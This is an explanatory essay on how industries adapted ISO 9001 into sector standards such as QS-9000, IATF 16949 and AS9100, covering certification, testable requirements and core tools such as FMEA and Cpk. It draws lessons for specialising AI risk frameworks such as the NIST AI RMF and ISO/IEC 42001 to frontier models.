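# Sector versions of quality standards and what they teach about adapting AI risk frameworks to frontier models

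## Generic standards, sector standards and AI risk frameworks

ISO 9001 is the international standard for quality management. It sets requirements for how an organisation keeps its work under control, from setting objectives and choosing suppliers to handling complaints. Organisations that meet the requirements can obtain a certificate to show their customers. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published the first edition in 1987 and the sixth on 16 September 2026. According to *ISO 9001:2026*, an article from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), more than a million organisations in 189 countries use the standard.

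ISO 9001 is a management system standard, so its requirements cover how an organisation runs its processes and do not describe the product. It is also a generic standard, which ISO wrote for organisations of any size in any industry. Because it has to fit a law firm as well as a maker of jet engines, it cannot cover either in much detail, and from the 1990s several industries wrote sector standards, versions of ISO 9001 for their own use. Similarly, people who work on AI risk have general frameworks for managing it and now want versions that fit frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

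ISO 9001 was itself meant to replace specialised quality standards. Defence ministries had long written their own quality rules for suppliers, such as the US Department of Defense's MIL-Q-9858 of 1959, and a firm with several government customers could face different rules in each contract. In 1979 Britain's national standards body published BS 5750, a quality standard for general use, which ISO used as the template for ISO 9001. Industries adopted ISO 9001 in place of many overlapping lists, but within a decade some were adding special requirements again.

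### One clause, and what it leaves open

Clause 6.2, on quality objectives, is typical of ISO 9001. The wording below comes from the final draft of the new edition, ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026). *ISO 9001 revision update*, a notice from the certification company LRQA to its clients, described the technical content as settled before publication.

The clause requires an organisation to set quality objectives "at relevant functions, levels and processes". The objectives must be measurable, consistent with the organisation's quality policy, and relevant to product conformity and customer satisfaction. The organisation must monitor, communicate, update and document them. When planning how to meet them, it must decide what it will do, what resources it will use, who is responsible, when the work will be finished and how it will judge the results.

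Clause 6.2 sets no numerical targets. If one maker of brake pads aims for fewer than 5,000 faulty pads per million and another for fewer than 50, both can satisfy the clause, and it gives an auditor no grounds for preferring the second. The organisation also chooses what to measure, provided the measure is relevant. The standard leaves much else to the organisation. It can draw the boundary of its own quality system, and it may treat a requirement as not applicable if it justifies doing so and the omission does not affect its ability to deliver conforming products. The organisation need not arrange its documents by ISO's clauses or use ISO's vocabulary.

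An ISO 9001 certificate is weak evidence of how good a product is. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum, states that the standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages quality, not for its goods or services. Certification does not imply that a product is superior or guarantee that every item will conform.

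Under the statement, a customer should still be able to expect a certified organisation to consistently supply products that meet the customer's requirements and the law's. Those requirements come from outside the standard, from a contract, a regulation or common practice in the trade. A certificate adds useful confidence when customers specify a great deal and can check what they get, but a firm whose customers specify little can reliably deliver something poor and keep its certificate. According to *Expected Outcomes of Accredited Certification*, a page from the US accreditation body ANAB, IAF and ISO issued the statement in July 2009. IAF (2019) replaced it with a single document for all management system standards.

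### From standard to certificate

ISO writes the standard but does not audit organisations or issue certificates, and it notes on its website that a company therefore cannot be "certified by ISO". Companies called certification bodies, such as BSI, DNV and LRQA, audit organisations against the standard and issue the certificates.

Certification bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which ISO publishes jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An accreditation body, usually the national one in the country where the certificate is issued, checks that a certification body is competent and follows the standard. Accreditation bodies follow ISO/IEC 17011 and recognise one another's decisions through an international association, so that a buyer in one country can rely on a certificate from another. That association was the IAF until 2026, when it merged with its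 counterpart for laboratories to form Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI). ISO's advice to would-be certifiers says that accreditation is optional. A certificate from an unaccredited body can look much like one from an accredited body.

An organisation seeking a certificate pays the certification body, which in turn pays fees to the accreditation body. The customers who rely on the certificate normally pay neither. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17021-1, 2015) recognises that the client's payment is "a potential threat to impartiality". It also lists subtler threats, such as auditors reviewing a system that their own firm helped to build, or becoming so familiar with a client that they rely on trust instead of evidence. A certification body must identify such threats, document how it reduces them, and refuse the work if a relationship makes the threat unacceptable,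 as when the client is its own wholly owned subsidiary. These rules reduce the conflict of interest but do not remove it, because an unhappy client can still switch to another certification body.

Auditors examine a sample of sites, records and activities, and the rules for certification bodies state explicitly that the result does not guarantee complete conformity. When auditors find an unmet requirement, they record a nonconformity. It is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results and minor otherwise, although several minor findings on the same point can add up to a major one. An organisation must correct any major nonconformity before it gets its certificate. Certificates are not graded and usually last three years, with surveillance audits during that time.

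### The Harmonized Structure and the 2026 edition

ISO publishes management system standards for many subjects besides quality, such as environmental management (ISO 14001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). Firms certified to several of these standards used to have to work with similar requirements arranged in different orders. ISO now requires its management system standards to share a clause layout and core text, called the Harmonized Structure (formerly the High Level Structure), which is set out in Annex SL of ISO's drafting rules. ISO 9001 adopted this structure in 2015.

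The requirements always occupy clauses 4 to 10, which cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. The order follows a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting on the results. The standards share much of their wording about policies, internal audits and management reviews, and most of the specialised content is in a few places. In ISO 9001 the largest of these is clause 8, on operation, which covers design, suppliers, production and the release of products and takes up about a third of the pages of requirements. A committee writing a new management system standard therefore starts with much of its text already fixed. However, the committee responsible for medical devices declined the structure in 2016.

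ISO (2026) presented the sixth edition as an update "for a new era of business". The changes are smaller than that suggests. DNV rates their extent as moderate and less than those of 2015. The main ones are these:

- Top management must now promote "quality culture and ethical behaviour", and the clauses on staff awareness and the working environment refer to both as well.
- The planning clause separates risks from opportunities, with actions for each.
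- The clause on changes to the quality system gives seven matters for the organisation to consider, where the 2015 edition had four.
- The duty to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, which ISO added by amendment in 2024, is now part of the main text.
- Twenty core terms from the Harmonized Structure appear in the standard itself, and a much longer annex explains the clauses without adding requirements.

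Global ACI (2026) allows three years for the transition to the 2026 edition. Accreditation bodies must be ready to assess against the new edition by 31 March 2027. Certification bodies must submit their transition declarations by 30 June 2027, and accreditation bodies must decide on them by 30 September 2027. From 31 March 2028, certification bodies may issue new accredited certificates only to the 2026 edition. Certificates to the 2015 edition lapse after 30 September 2029. Even a moderate revision therefore takes more than a year to work through the accreditation and certification bodies before it binds every new applicant.

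### What makes a requirement testable

The new duty to promote quality culture is an example of a requirement that is hard to fail. ISO explains in a note that culture and ethical behaviour show in an organisation's "shared values, attitudes, practices and actions". An auditor could ask the managing director what the company does to promote them and hear about a poster, a speech and an induction course. Nothing in the clause settles whether that is enough, and two competent auditors could reasonably disagree. DNV already sells a course on how to measure the implementation of quality culture, which suggests that the clause alone does not make clear how to do this.

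A testable requirement names an action and the evidence for it precisely enough for an auditor to record a failure. In ISO standards it must use "shall", which marks a requirement, rather than "should", which marks a recommendation, because an auditor can record a nonconformity only when a requirement is not met. But "shall" is not sufficient, as the culture clause shows. One way to check a requirement is to try writing the auditor's finding in advance. If the writer cannot name the record that would be missing or the action that would not have been taken, the requirement is not testable.

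Here is how the same demand might read in a testable form (the wording is an illustration and comes from no standard):

> Every twelve months, top management shall use an anonymous survey to ask all employees who approve products for release whether anyone has pressed them to approve a product that failed inspection. Within sixty days of the survey, top management shall record its decision on each reported case.

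An auditor can now ask for the survey, its date, the list of people who received it and the decisions. If the last survey is two years old, the auditor has clear grounds for a finding.

The survey, however, covers only one symptom of a bad culture, and a firm whose staff are afraid to answer honestly would pass. The intervals of twelve months and sixty days are a drafter's guess. Testable requirements usually have weaknesses like these, which is why committees so often settle for a vague version that at least refers to what they care about.

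The strength of a requirement depends partly on its verb. Trevino argues in a November 2026 trade column, *The Standard You Stopped Reading In 1996 Just Rewrote Your 2030 Audit*, that under the new edition organisations must communicate changes to the quality system, monitor whether they worked and review the results. The final draft is weaker, because it states only that organisations "shall consider" those matters. An auditor can ask for evidence that somebody considered monitoring a change, such as a line in the minutes, but would have trouble recording a failure just because nobody monitored it.

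A testable requirement can still be lenient. "Quality objectives shall be measurable" is testable, because an objective such as "delight our customers" plainly breaks it. But a brake-pad maker that tolerates 5,000 faults per million has a measurable objective. Whoever adapts a general text therefore has to word each requirement so that a firm can fail it, and set a threshold strict enough for failure to be meaningful. ISO 9001 mostly does the first and leaves the second to the organisation and its customers.

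### Three ways to specialise a generic text

The lightest way to adapt a generic standard is to leave its text unchanged and add an interpretation guide, as the software industry did with ISO 9001. The guide explains what each clause means in a given trade, such as what counts as "design" or "production" for a company that writes software. It only makes recommendations, so a firm cannot fail an audit against it, and the firm's certificate remains an ordinary ISO 9001 certificate. The standard does not split into separate versions, and when ISO revises it, the industry only has to revise its guide. The weakness is that this approach depends on auditors who know the trade well enough to apply the guide.

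The second way keeps the text of ISO 9001 and adds requirements to it, as the car, aerospace and telecoms industries did. A firm that meets the sector standard also meets ISO 9001, and the additions can be as testable as the industry wants. But whenever ISO publishes a new edition of ISO 9001, the owners of the sector standard must either revise their own document or keep building on a superseded one.

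ISO's introduction to the new edition describes both practices among its own sector documents, some of which add requirements while others only give guidance. The third way is to write a separate standard, which may borrow most of ISO 9001 but can drop or contradict whatever does not suit the sector. The makers of medical devices did this, and their standard differs from ISO 9001 even in what it means by risk. Separate standards have a disadvantage for firms that serve more than one market, because conformity with one no longer implies conformity with the other.

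The best way to adapt a generic standard to an industry depends on what is wrong with the text. If the clauses are sound but hard for people in the trade to understand, a guide is enough. If the industry agrees with the clauses but needs more than they require, it can add to them. A separate standard is hard to justify unless part of the generic text is an obstacle, such as a goal that conflicts with what the industry's regulators want. An industry can also combine a guide with additions, or change its approach later.

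### The general texts on AI risk

Three documents play the part of the generic text for AI.

ISO 31000 is ISO's general guideline on managing risk of any kind, from currency losses to fires. It describes how an organisation should identify, analyse and evaluate its risks, decide how to treat them, and monitor them. It contains only recommendations, and ISO does not intend it for certification. It matters mostly for its vocabulary. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), a comparison of the main AI governance texts, traces a line from ISO 31000 through ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO 31000 to AI, to the two documents below.

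The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. Its use is voluntary and there is no certificate. Its recommendations fall under four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture. Map covers the setting in which an organisation uses an AI system and the risks that arise there. Measure covers analysing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers deciding which to act on and how. Under each function the framework lists outcomes, such as having a process for reporting incidents, and users decide how to achieve them.

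NIST expected that users would need to specialise the framework, and it lets them do so by writing profiles, which select, rank and add to the framework's outcomes for a particular use, sector or technology. A hospital might write one for diagnostic software. NIST also allows cross-sectoral profiles for technologies that many sectors share, and it published one for generative AI in July 2024. A profile resembles the second way of specialising because it keeps the base text and builds on it, but everything in it remains a suggestion, so its force is closer to that of an interpretation guide.

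ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first international standard for an AI management system and the closest counterpart to ISO 9001. It has the same clauses 4 to 10 under the Harmonized Structure, and accredited bodies certify organisations against it on the same three-year cycle. An annex adds 38 controls under nine objectives. Organisations must assess their AI risks, as well as an AI system's impact on people and society where that could be high. Dhiman notes that the standard governs the organisation's processes and leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. Its certificate therefore has the same limits as an ISO 9001 certificate. It is evidence that a developer has a working system for managing AI risk, but not that a given model is safe.

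### "General-purpose" and the idea of a sector

Every sector standard depends on an industry that knows what its product is for. A brake pad is for stopping a car, and that purpose determines how the pad can fail, which tests are worth running, who regulates it, and which buyers will insist on seeing results. A sector committee can write detailed requirements because its members already share this knowledge.

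A general-purpose AI model may draft school essays, write code for a bank and answer a patient's questions. Other companies build it into products that its developer may never see. Its hazards depend partly on these uses, and a profile for any one use would miss most of the others. Dhiman lists general-purpose AI, along with AI agents that act on their own, among the areas where all three texts he compares (ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the European Union's AI Act) increasingly fall short.

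One answer is to define the sector by how its members make the product. Frontier developers are few, they train their models by similar methods, and some of the gravest risks, such as help with building weapons, come from the model's abilities and exist before anyone has chosen a use for it. A document for that sector could set requirements for training, testing and security, while hospitals and banks would have their own profiles. NIST's cross-sectoral profiles are a step in this direction. This seems the more promising definition of "sector" for frontier models, though it lacks the known use to test against that made the older standards concrete.

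ISO 9001 also measures quality by what customers and the law require, and it applies the word "product" only to things "intended for, or required by, a customer". Other people count as interested parties, but the organisation decides which of them are relevant. Somebody harmed by a stranger's misuse of a model bought nothing from the developer and had no part in the specification. A model that a developer trains and keeps for its own staff is a borderline case under the definition of a product, since nobody outside the company has ordered it.

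## Cars: from QS-9000 to IATF 16949

By the time ISO published ISO 9001 in 1987, the large carmakers already had their own quality rules for suppliers. *Trends in Teaching Supplier Quality Assurance in the Global Automotive Industry* (Attia and Rathod, 2005) lists Chrysler's Supplier Quality Assurance Manual, Ford's Q-101 Quality System Standard and General Motors' Targets for Excellence. Frontier AI developers have similarly written their own safety policies, but the carmakers wrote their manuals for other firms, which had to comply or lose the business.

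A firm that sold the same hose to all three carmakers had to keep three sets of paperwork and undergo three sets of audits. ISO 9001 did not end this duplication because it was too general for the carmakers, who wanted evidence about particular parts and processes before anything reached an assembly line.

### National standards replace company manuals

Chrysler, Ford and GM merged their manuals in August 1994 as QS-9000, which several truck makers also adopted. It opened with the twenty elements of ISO 9001:1994, reproduced word for word in italics, with the carmakers' additions in ordinary type. The next part covered matters outside ISO 9001, such as the approval of new parts. The last section listed the requirements that Chrysler, Ford, GM and the truck makers each still set separately.

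According to Jones and Franco's *A quality manager's guide to QS-9000*, suppliers also needed six supplementary manuals. Radley Smith, who represented Ford in the drafting, said, "No QS-9000, no invitations to bid on new business." Rob Kantner, a consultant, knew of no organisation that had adopted QS-9000 unless a customer demanded it, though many of his clients had adopted ISO 9001 voluntarily.

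European carmakers had their own standards. French suppliers worked to EAQF, Italian ones to AVSQ, and German ones to VDA 6.1, which the German car industry association, the VDA, first issued in 1991. Like QS-9000, VDA 6.1 built on ISO 9001:1994. The two overlapped heavily, but VDA 6.1 had extra questions on subjects such as corporate strategy and employee satisfaction. Germany's carmakers made it mandatory for suppliers from April 1999, and Volkswagen also required it of North American firms that supplied its Mexican plants. A parts maker in Ohio could therefore need QS-9000 for Ford and VDA 6.1 for Volkswagen, and pay for two audits of a system built on the same twenty ISO elements.

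### One document in 1999

In 1996 the American, French, German and Italian carmakers and their trade associations formed the International Automotive Task Force (IATF) to write a single standard. The Europeans pushed hardest because they had the most standards to reconcile, and mergers such as Daimler-Benz's with Chrysler made the duplication worse. The IATF drafted the text with ISO's quality management committee, and ISO published it in March 1999 as ISO/TS 16949. "TS" stands for technical specification, which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard.

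Smith's *ISO/TS 16949* (1999) compares the new standard with QS-9000 element by element. Many of the changes turned advice into duties. A note in QS-9000 had suggested that staff responsible for quality should have the authority to stop production. ISO/TS 16949 required this, and also required such staff on every shift. Job instructions now "shall" be within reach at each work station, where QS-9000 had "should". Suppliers had to study the capability of every new process and tell the customer if they had shipped faulty material. An auditor can check all of these requirements. Smith found the duty to have procedures for developing and verifying the whole production process one of the "murkier" additions.

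Suppliers were slow to adopt ISO/TS 16949 at first. Whitmore and Kalogeridis, writing in 2002, counted about 1,700 certificates to it and more than 22,000 to QS-9000. American carmakers still accepted QS-9000, so their suppliers had no reason to change.

The 2000 edition of ISO 9001 ended the deadlock. It replaced the twenty elements, which QS-9000 still quoted, with a structure based on an organisation's processes. The IATF rewrote ISO/TS 16949 to match in 2002. Chrysler, Ford and GM chose not to rewrite QS-9000 and announced that it would expire on 14 December 2006. For its last three years, QS-9000 was based on an edition of ISO 9001 that ISO had withdrawn, and a QS-9000 certificate no longer counted as an ISO 9001 certificate.

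The carmakers had also lost confidence in QS-9000 certificates. Attia and Rathod report that many problem suppliers had obtained them, and Kantner complained of "serious inconsistency" among certification bodies. The IATF set up its own supervision on top of ordinary accreditation. It signed contracts with selected certification bodies, 48 of them by 2002, and opened five oversight offices that train and examine auditors and send observers to watch audits. Joe Bransky of GM warned at the 2002 launch that if the process lacked integrity, "we'll be trying something else". The carmakers in the group accept certificates only from bodies that the IATF recognises (IATF 2017). This gives them a say over the auditors, which buyers who rely on ISO 9001 certificates in most industries don't have.

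### Why ISO no longer publishes it

When ISO revised ISO 9001 again in 2015 to fit the Harmonized Structure, the automotive document had to change too. This time the IATF published the new edition itself, in October 2016, as IATF 16949. BSI (2016) told its clients that the document was no longer an ISO standard and that they should use it as a supplement to ISO 9001:2015, not on its own.

The IATF and ISO had disagreed over copyright, not quality management. Earlier editions printed the whole of ISO 9001 in boxes, with the automotive requirements outside them. The IATF later told suppliers that it and ISO had failed to reach a licensing agreement for a combined text, and that it had published its own requirements separately to avoid further delay. Suppliers now buy two documents and read them side by side. The clause numbers still match, and a firm cannot meet IATF 16949 without also meeting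 ISO 9001, so the sector standard stayed aligned with its base.

Because the IATF publishes its own standard, it can amend it quickly. It issues "sanctioned interpretations", which change how suppliers and auditors must read a requirement. An auditor can then record a nonconformity against the new reading, according to VDA QMC's *FAQs and SIs of the IATF*. The IATF had issued interpretation number 30 by November 2025, while ISO amended ISO 9001:2015 only once over the same period.

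### Five tools and one shaft

The car industry's most distinctive additions to ISO 9001 are five techniques that suppliers call the core tools. The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), the American trade association in the IATF, publishes a manual for each. To see how they fit together, suppose a supplier has to make a steel gearbox shaft 20.00 mm in diameter, and the customer will accept anything from 19.90 to 20.10 mm.

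Work starts with advanced product quality planning, usually before the design is final. The supplier appoints a team, sets dates for design, tooling and trial production, and has managers review quality risks, costs and lead times at each milestone. The most important result is the control plan, a table of every feature that needs checking, with the gauge, the sample size, the frequency and the action to take when a reading is out of range. For the shaft's diameter, an operator might have to measure five shafts an hour and stop the grinder if one is outside the limits. AIAG revises these manuals on its own schedule. The third edition of the planning manual came out in March 2024, and Ford required suppliers to use it by the end of that year.

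The team also carries out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). For every step of design and manufacture, it lists what could go wrong and rates each fault on three scales from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. Severity measures how bad the effect would be, occurrence how often the cause is likely to arise, and detection how likely the checks are to miss the fault. For decades teams multiplied the three ratings to get a risk priority number and dealt with the faults with the highest numbers first.

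Suppose heat treatment occasionally leaves a crack that could lock the gearbox at speed. The team rates it 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and multiplies the ratings to get 54. A rough finish that makes the gearbox whine faintly gets 3, 6 and 5, for a score of 90. A team that works from the highest score down will fix the whine before the crack. Multiplying the ratings is a mistake because they are only rankings. A severity of 9 does not mean three times as much harm as a severity of 3, but multiplying the ratings assumes it does.

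AIAG and the VDA replaced the risk priority number in a joint handbook in 2019. Teams now use a table to convert each combination of ratings into an "action priority" of high, medium or low. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. In the example, both faults get a low priority, the crack because it is rare and the checks would probably catch it. The new method therefore no longer ranks the whine above the crack, but it doesn't rank the crack first either. Its advantage is clearer if the inspection for cracks is weaker and the team rates detection at 5. The crack's old score would then be 90, the same as the whine's, but the table gives the crack a medium priority and the whine a low one. Ford's part-approval rules accepted the handbook's format from 30 September 2024, according to the IATF (2024).

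An FMEA can still be a desk exercise in which engineers list only the faults they already know. Ford therefore requires a "reverse FMEA" on the factory floor once the equipment is running. SMP Automotive's *Ford Motor Company Customer Specific Requirements for Suppliers (Tiern)* (2025), a summary of Ford's rules that the parts maker wrote for its own suppliers, describes engineers and operators trying to make bad parts and to defeat the devices meant to prevent them. They then add what they find to the FMEA.

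The supplier has to test the gauge before anyone can trust its readings of the shaft's diameter. In a measurement systems analysis under Ford's rules, three operators each measure at least ten parts three times. Readings vary because one operator gets slightly different results from the same shaft and because operators use the gauge differently. The supplier combines both sources of variation and compares the total with the width of the tolerance, which is 0.20 mm here. If the combined standard deviation is 0.005 mm, the usual spread of six standard deviations is 0.03 mm, or 15% of the tolerance. Ford accepts anything below 10% and rejects anything above 30%. This gauge falls in between, so the supplier would need permission from the customer's engineer.

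The supplier can now judge the grinding process itself. The capability index Cpk compares the distance from the average part to the nearer limit with the natural spread of the process, which engineers take as three standard deviations on each side. Suppose that the shafts average 20.02 mm with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm. The upper limit is 0.08 mm away and the lower limit 0.12 mm away, so:

Cpk = 0.08 / (3 × 0.02) = 1.33

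If the diameters follow a normal distribution, about 32 shafts in a million will be too thick. Under AIAG's customary thresholds for a new part, an index above 1.67 passes, one below 1.33 fails, and the customer decides about anything in between. The shaft is at the bottom of that middle range, so the supplier should expect questions from the customer. For parts already in production, Ford requires an index above 1.33, which the shaft barely meets.

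The cheapest improvement is to adjust the grinder so that the average shaft measures 20.00 mm. Both limits are then 0.10 mm from the average, and the index rises to 1.67 even though the shafts vary as much as before. The expected number of bad shafts per million falls from 32 to fewer than one.

The threshold is less exact than it looks, for two reasons. First, Cpk uses the variation within small groups of parts made close together, whereas Ford's rule for continuing production uses Ppk, which includes all the variation over a longer run. Ppk is usually lower because tools wear and batches of steel differ. If the long-run standard deviation were 0.022 mm, the shaft's Ppk would be 1.21 and it would fail. Second, the index is an estimate from a sample. With 100 shafts, a common size for an initial study, a calculated value of 1.33 is compatible with a true value from about 1.1 to 1.5. A firm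 rule at 1.33 is easy to audit, but it will fail some good processes and pass some poor ones.

SMP Automotive's document states that sampling the finished product is not sufficient for Ford's "critical characteristics", which are features that affect safety or legal compliance, and that suppliers must have controls that prevent them from shipping a bad part.

The supplier submits all of this evidence through the production part approval process. It makes a trial run at the production rate and sends the customer sample parts, the FMEA, the control plan, the results of the measurement and capability studies, and a signed warrant that the parts meet the specification. Normal deliveries begin only once the customer approves. QS-9000 recommended that suppliers put their own subcontractors through such a process, and ISO/TS 16949 made a customer-recognised approval process mandatory.

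IATF 16949 requires suppliers to study their processes and maintain the results specified in the customer's approval process. The customer sets the number, so the figure of 1.67 does not appear in the standard. Strictness therefore depends on the customer, as it does under ISO 9001, but carmakers specify a threshold in writing and can reject the part.

### How far the certificate spread

Franceschini, Galetto and colleagues (2011), in *ISO/TS 16949*, used ISO's annual survey of certificates to track how the specification spread. The total rose from 10,019 in 2004 to 39,320 in 2008, across 81 countries. To estimate how much further it could spread, they scaled up the supplier numbers published by some large carmakers to world production, which gave about 250,000 direct and indirect suppliers. About 16% of these therefore had a certificate.

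That percentage is rough, and it understates how common certification was among firms that sold directly to carmakers. The 250,000 include many suppliers several steps down the supply chain, whose customers often did not ask for a certificate. The survey also counted certificates rather than sites, and one certificate can cover several factories.

Some of the growth probably came from companies replacing QS-9000, which expired at the end of 2006. The number of ISO/TS 16949 certificates rose by almost 11,000 that year. Franceschini and colleagues fitted an S-shaped growth curve to the five annual totals and predicted that the number would level off at about 43,000 by the end of 2012, but BSI's *ISO/TS 16949 Automotive* later reported more than 47,500. The curve assumed that no outside event would disturb the growth, even though QS-9000 expired in the middle of the period.

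Certificates spread where buyers demanded them. Japan made about 16% of the world's vehicles in 2008 but had only 1,189 certificates, 3% of the total. China made 13% and had 10,144, more than a quarter. Japan's large carmakers thought well of the specification but did not require it, because they preferred to deal with each supplier individually. Chinese parts makers needed the certificate to sell to both foreign and domestic carmakers. The growth in certificates is therefore evidence of the buyers' power more than of the standard's merits.

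Detroit was also trying to catch up with Japanese carmakers. Munro and Bowen, two quality specialists writing in 2003, thought that GM and Ford had improved greatly over twenty years but still trailed the Japanese companies in some key areas. Toyota evidently could build good cars without requiring its suppliers to get certified. Certification could still be useful to companies that had never worked as closely with their suppliers as Toyota did.

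### Suppliers' results under QS-9000

In *Linking QS‐9000 to quality performance outcomes*, industrial engineer Dana Johnson (2001) studied whether QS-9000 improved results at Johnson Controls, a large direct supplier to carmakers, and its main suppliers in the United States and Canada. Johnson Controls had chosen to make its own suppliers register, though QS-9000 did not require it to. Defects per million parts fell, but deliveries increasingly missed their deadlines, and she found no direct link between registration and all the measures of performance.

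The study design cannot show why. Stricter checks may have held up shipments, or firms may have put their effort into the measure that auditors looked at most. By then, ISO/TS 16949 had added requirements that suppliers schedule production around customers' needs and warn both the customer and the carrier of a delay.

*Empirical study of second‐tier automotive suppliers achieving QS‐9000* (Johnson, 2002) surveyed Johnson Controls' registered suppliers in North America about how they were organised and how well they thought they were doing, then compared their answers with their actual defect and delivery records. Using the records is a strength because managers who have just paid for a certificate are poor judges of its value. But every supplier surveyed was registered. Without an unregistered comparison group, which the better studies of ISO 9001 include, the survey could show which registered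 firms did well but not what registration had contributed.

In the summer of 2000 Johnson also sent a questionnaire to 1,000 sites chosen at random from the more than 6,200 registered in the United States. Only 153 (15%) replied, and firms that found registration worthwhile may have been more likely to do so. The answers suggested that a few broad organisational factors predicted performance, and that managers supported QS-9000 mainly by giving problem-solving teams more authority.

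Carmakers did not treat the certificate as sufficient either. Munro and Bowen describe Ford's separate Q1 award, which dates from the early 1980s. Certification was only one of its conditions. Each supplier started with 1,000 points and lost points for faulty parts, late deliveries, stopped shipments and similar failures. A supplier that fell below 850 had to submit an improvement plan, and Ford put it on probation if the plan failed.

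### The return of the customers' lists

The 1999 merger did not abolish the carmakers' individual demands. To satisfy a carmaker, a supplier certified to ISO/TS 16949 still had to meet that company's customer-specific requirements, and at the 2002 launch IATF speakers told suppliers that these mattered as much as the standard itself. The 2016 edition was stricter. According to DEKRA, a certification body, a supplier needs a process for evaluating each customer's requirements and deciding where they apply in its own quality system.

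These lists change often. The IATF's *Latest News* (2026) records at least twelve revisions between January 2025 and June 2026. Ford and GM each made three, Renault two, and Stellantis, Geely, Volvo and Iveco one each. Some only repaired links, but others affected factory work. From January 2025, for example, GM required suppliers to measure every dimension on at least five parts.

Each list gains more versions as parts makers pass it down the supply chain. SMP Automotive has condensed Ford's requirements into a sixteen-page document for its own suppliers and has revised it eight times since 2021. Huf Group's *Transfer the Customer Specific Requirements to suppliers* (2025) is another version of the same Ford rules. Both require a yearly check of every dimension on at least five parts, and Huf also requires a signed warrant, material certificates and a capability study with the check. A small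 firm that makes plastic clips for both companies has to follow two paraphrases of one Ford document.

Under the audit rules in force since January 2025, a certification body can suspend a supplier's certificate over a customer's complaint about its performance. DNV's *Impact on certification audits* notes that the supplier then has twenty days to respond. In June 2025, Ford added "zero-tolerance" measures and new criteria for giving a supplier red status (IATF, 2025). These rules tie the certificate to delivered parts more closely than ISO 9001 does. A supplier in trouble with one carmaker can therefore lose the certificate it needs for all the others.

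Besides serving each company's habits, the lists let a carmaker change its requirements in weeks, while changing a sector standard takes years and the agreement of competitors. For example, GM included a software assessment in its January 2025 revision, and Ford added an appendix on software in June 2026. The IATF is only now working on stronger software requirements for everyone.

### The second edition

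The IATF began revising IATF 16949 in October 2024. In July 2026 it set out five priorities: simpler and clearer text, software quality, the management of suppliers further down the chain, the launch of new products, and customer-specific requirements (IATF, 2026). It acknowledged that suppliers consistently describe customer-specific requirements as a significant challenge. It plans to identify the requirements that carmakers have in common and move them into the standard "where possible".

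The yearly measurement of five parts, which Ford and GM already have in common, is an obvious candidate for the shared standard. The limits for gauge error might be another. Much of the rest will be harder to move, because it refers to one company's forms, web portals and scoring systems. Ford's June 2026 revision, for instance, changed the names of a packaging procedure and the software in which its engineers record deviations, changes that no shared standard can absorb. Each requirement that moves will also lengthen a text that the IATF has promised to simplify, unless the carmakers delete the matching entries from their own lists.

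Agreement may become harder as the group grows, because a rule that suits Ford and GM must also suit the new members. The group had eleven carmakers in August 2025, according to Quality Magazine (2025), and the Chinese companies BYD and Chery joined in March and June 2026.

The IATF expects to publish the second edition in mid-2027 and calls its dates indicative. The transition will end in September 2029, at the same time as the ISO 9001 transition, which would give suppliers a little over two years. They had just under two in 2016, when the IATF (2016) set 14 September 2018 as the last day for certificates to the old specification. Because the end date depends on ISO, any delay in drafting will leave suppliers less time.

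## Aerospace: AS9100 and its regional editions

Aircraft makers arrived at a sector standard much as carmakers did. In the 1990s the US government adopted ISO 9001 and withdrew its military quality specifications, and the large aerospace companies told suppliers to base their quality systems on ISO 9001. The companies then added their own supplements, such as Boeing's D1-9000, and so brought back the duplication that ISO 9001 was meant to end. In 1997 the main American manufacturers agreed on AS9000, which kept ISO 9001:1994 and added 27 requirements. Boeing and others then dropped their supplements.

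AS9000 was an American standard, but the aerospace industry buys its parts worldwide. In December 1998, companies and trade associations from the Americas, Europe and Asia formed the International Aerospace Quality Group (IAQG), which produced a common standard, numbered 9100, the following year. The new standard contained 55 additions to ISO 9001:1994.

### One text under several names

Each region published the 9100 text under its own name, as AS9100 in the Americas, EN 9100 in Europe and JIS Q 9100 in Japan. The requirements matched, so the editions were not rivals as QS-9000 and VDA 6.1 were. SAE International's *Requirements for Aerospace Quality Management System Certification/Registrations Programs* (2013) records the members' commitment to treat certificates to any of the editions as equivalent.

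The drawback of regional editions was delay and confusion. According to the IAQG's standards register (2026), the American and Japanese versions of the current edition date from 20 September 2016, but the European version dates from 30 May 2018. Each region held its own ballot and used its own numbering. NSF, a certification body, recalls that people needed a "decoder ring" to work out that AS9100D, JIS Q 9100:2016 and EN 9100:2018 were the same standard.

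The aerospace group handled ISO's 2000 rewrite of ISO 9001 better than the Detroit automakers did with QS-9000. AS9100 Revision A (2001) contained two models, one based on the old ISO 9001 and one on the new, and let firms move from the first to the second. Revision B deleted the old model in 2004. Buyers complained that suppliers who were repeatedly late or shipped bad parts could keep their certificates. In response, Revision C (2009) required firms to measure conformity and on-time delivery, and new audit rules replaced the clause-by-clause checklist with evidence that processes worked. Revision D followed in 2016 and is still current.

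The next edition will go to a single ballot and be called IA9100 everywhere. In *Status of the Development of IA9100, Quality Management Systems*, an article for NASA, Plante explains that the new prefix follows from a 2022 publishing agreement between the IAQG and SAE International.

IA9100, the next edition of AS9100, is behind schedule. The IAQG began work in 2021 and hoped to publish in 2024, but AS9100 reprints ISO's copyrighted text with the aerospace additions in bold italics, so a new edition has to wait for ISO. The group circulated a draft based on the old ISO text in November 2023 and received 388 comments. In 2025 it planned an interim edition, still based on ISO 9001:2015. Amtivo's *Aerospace Standard Revision* (2025), a running log kept by a certification body, records that the interim edition's date slipped from 2025 to March 2026. The February 2026 register still listed the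 2016 text as current.

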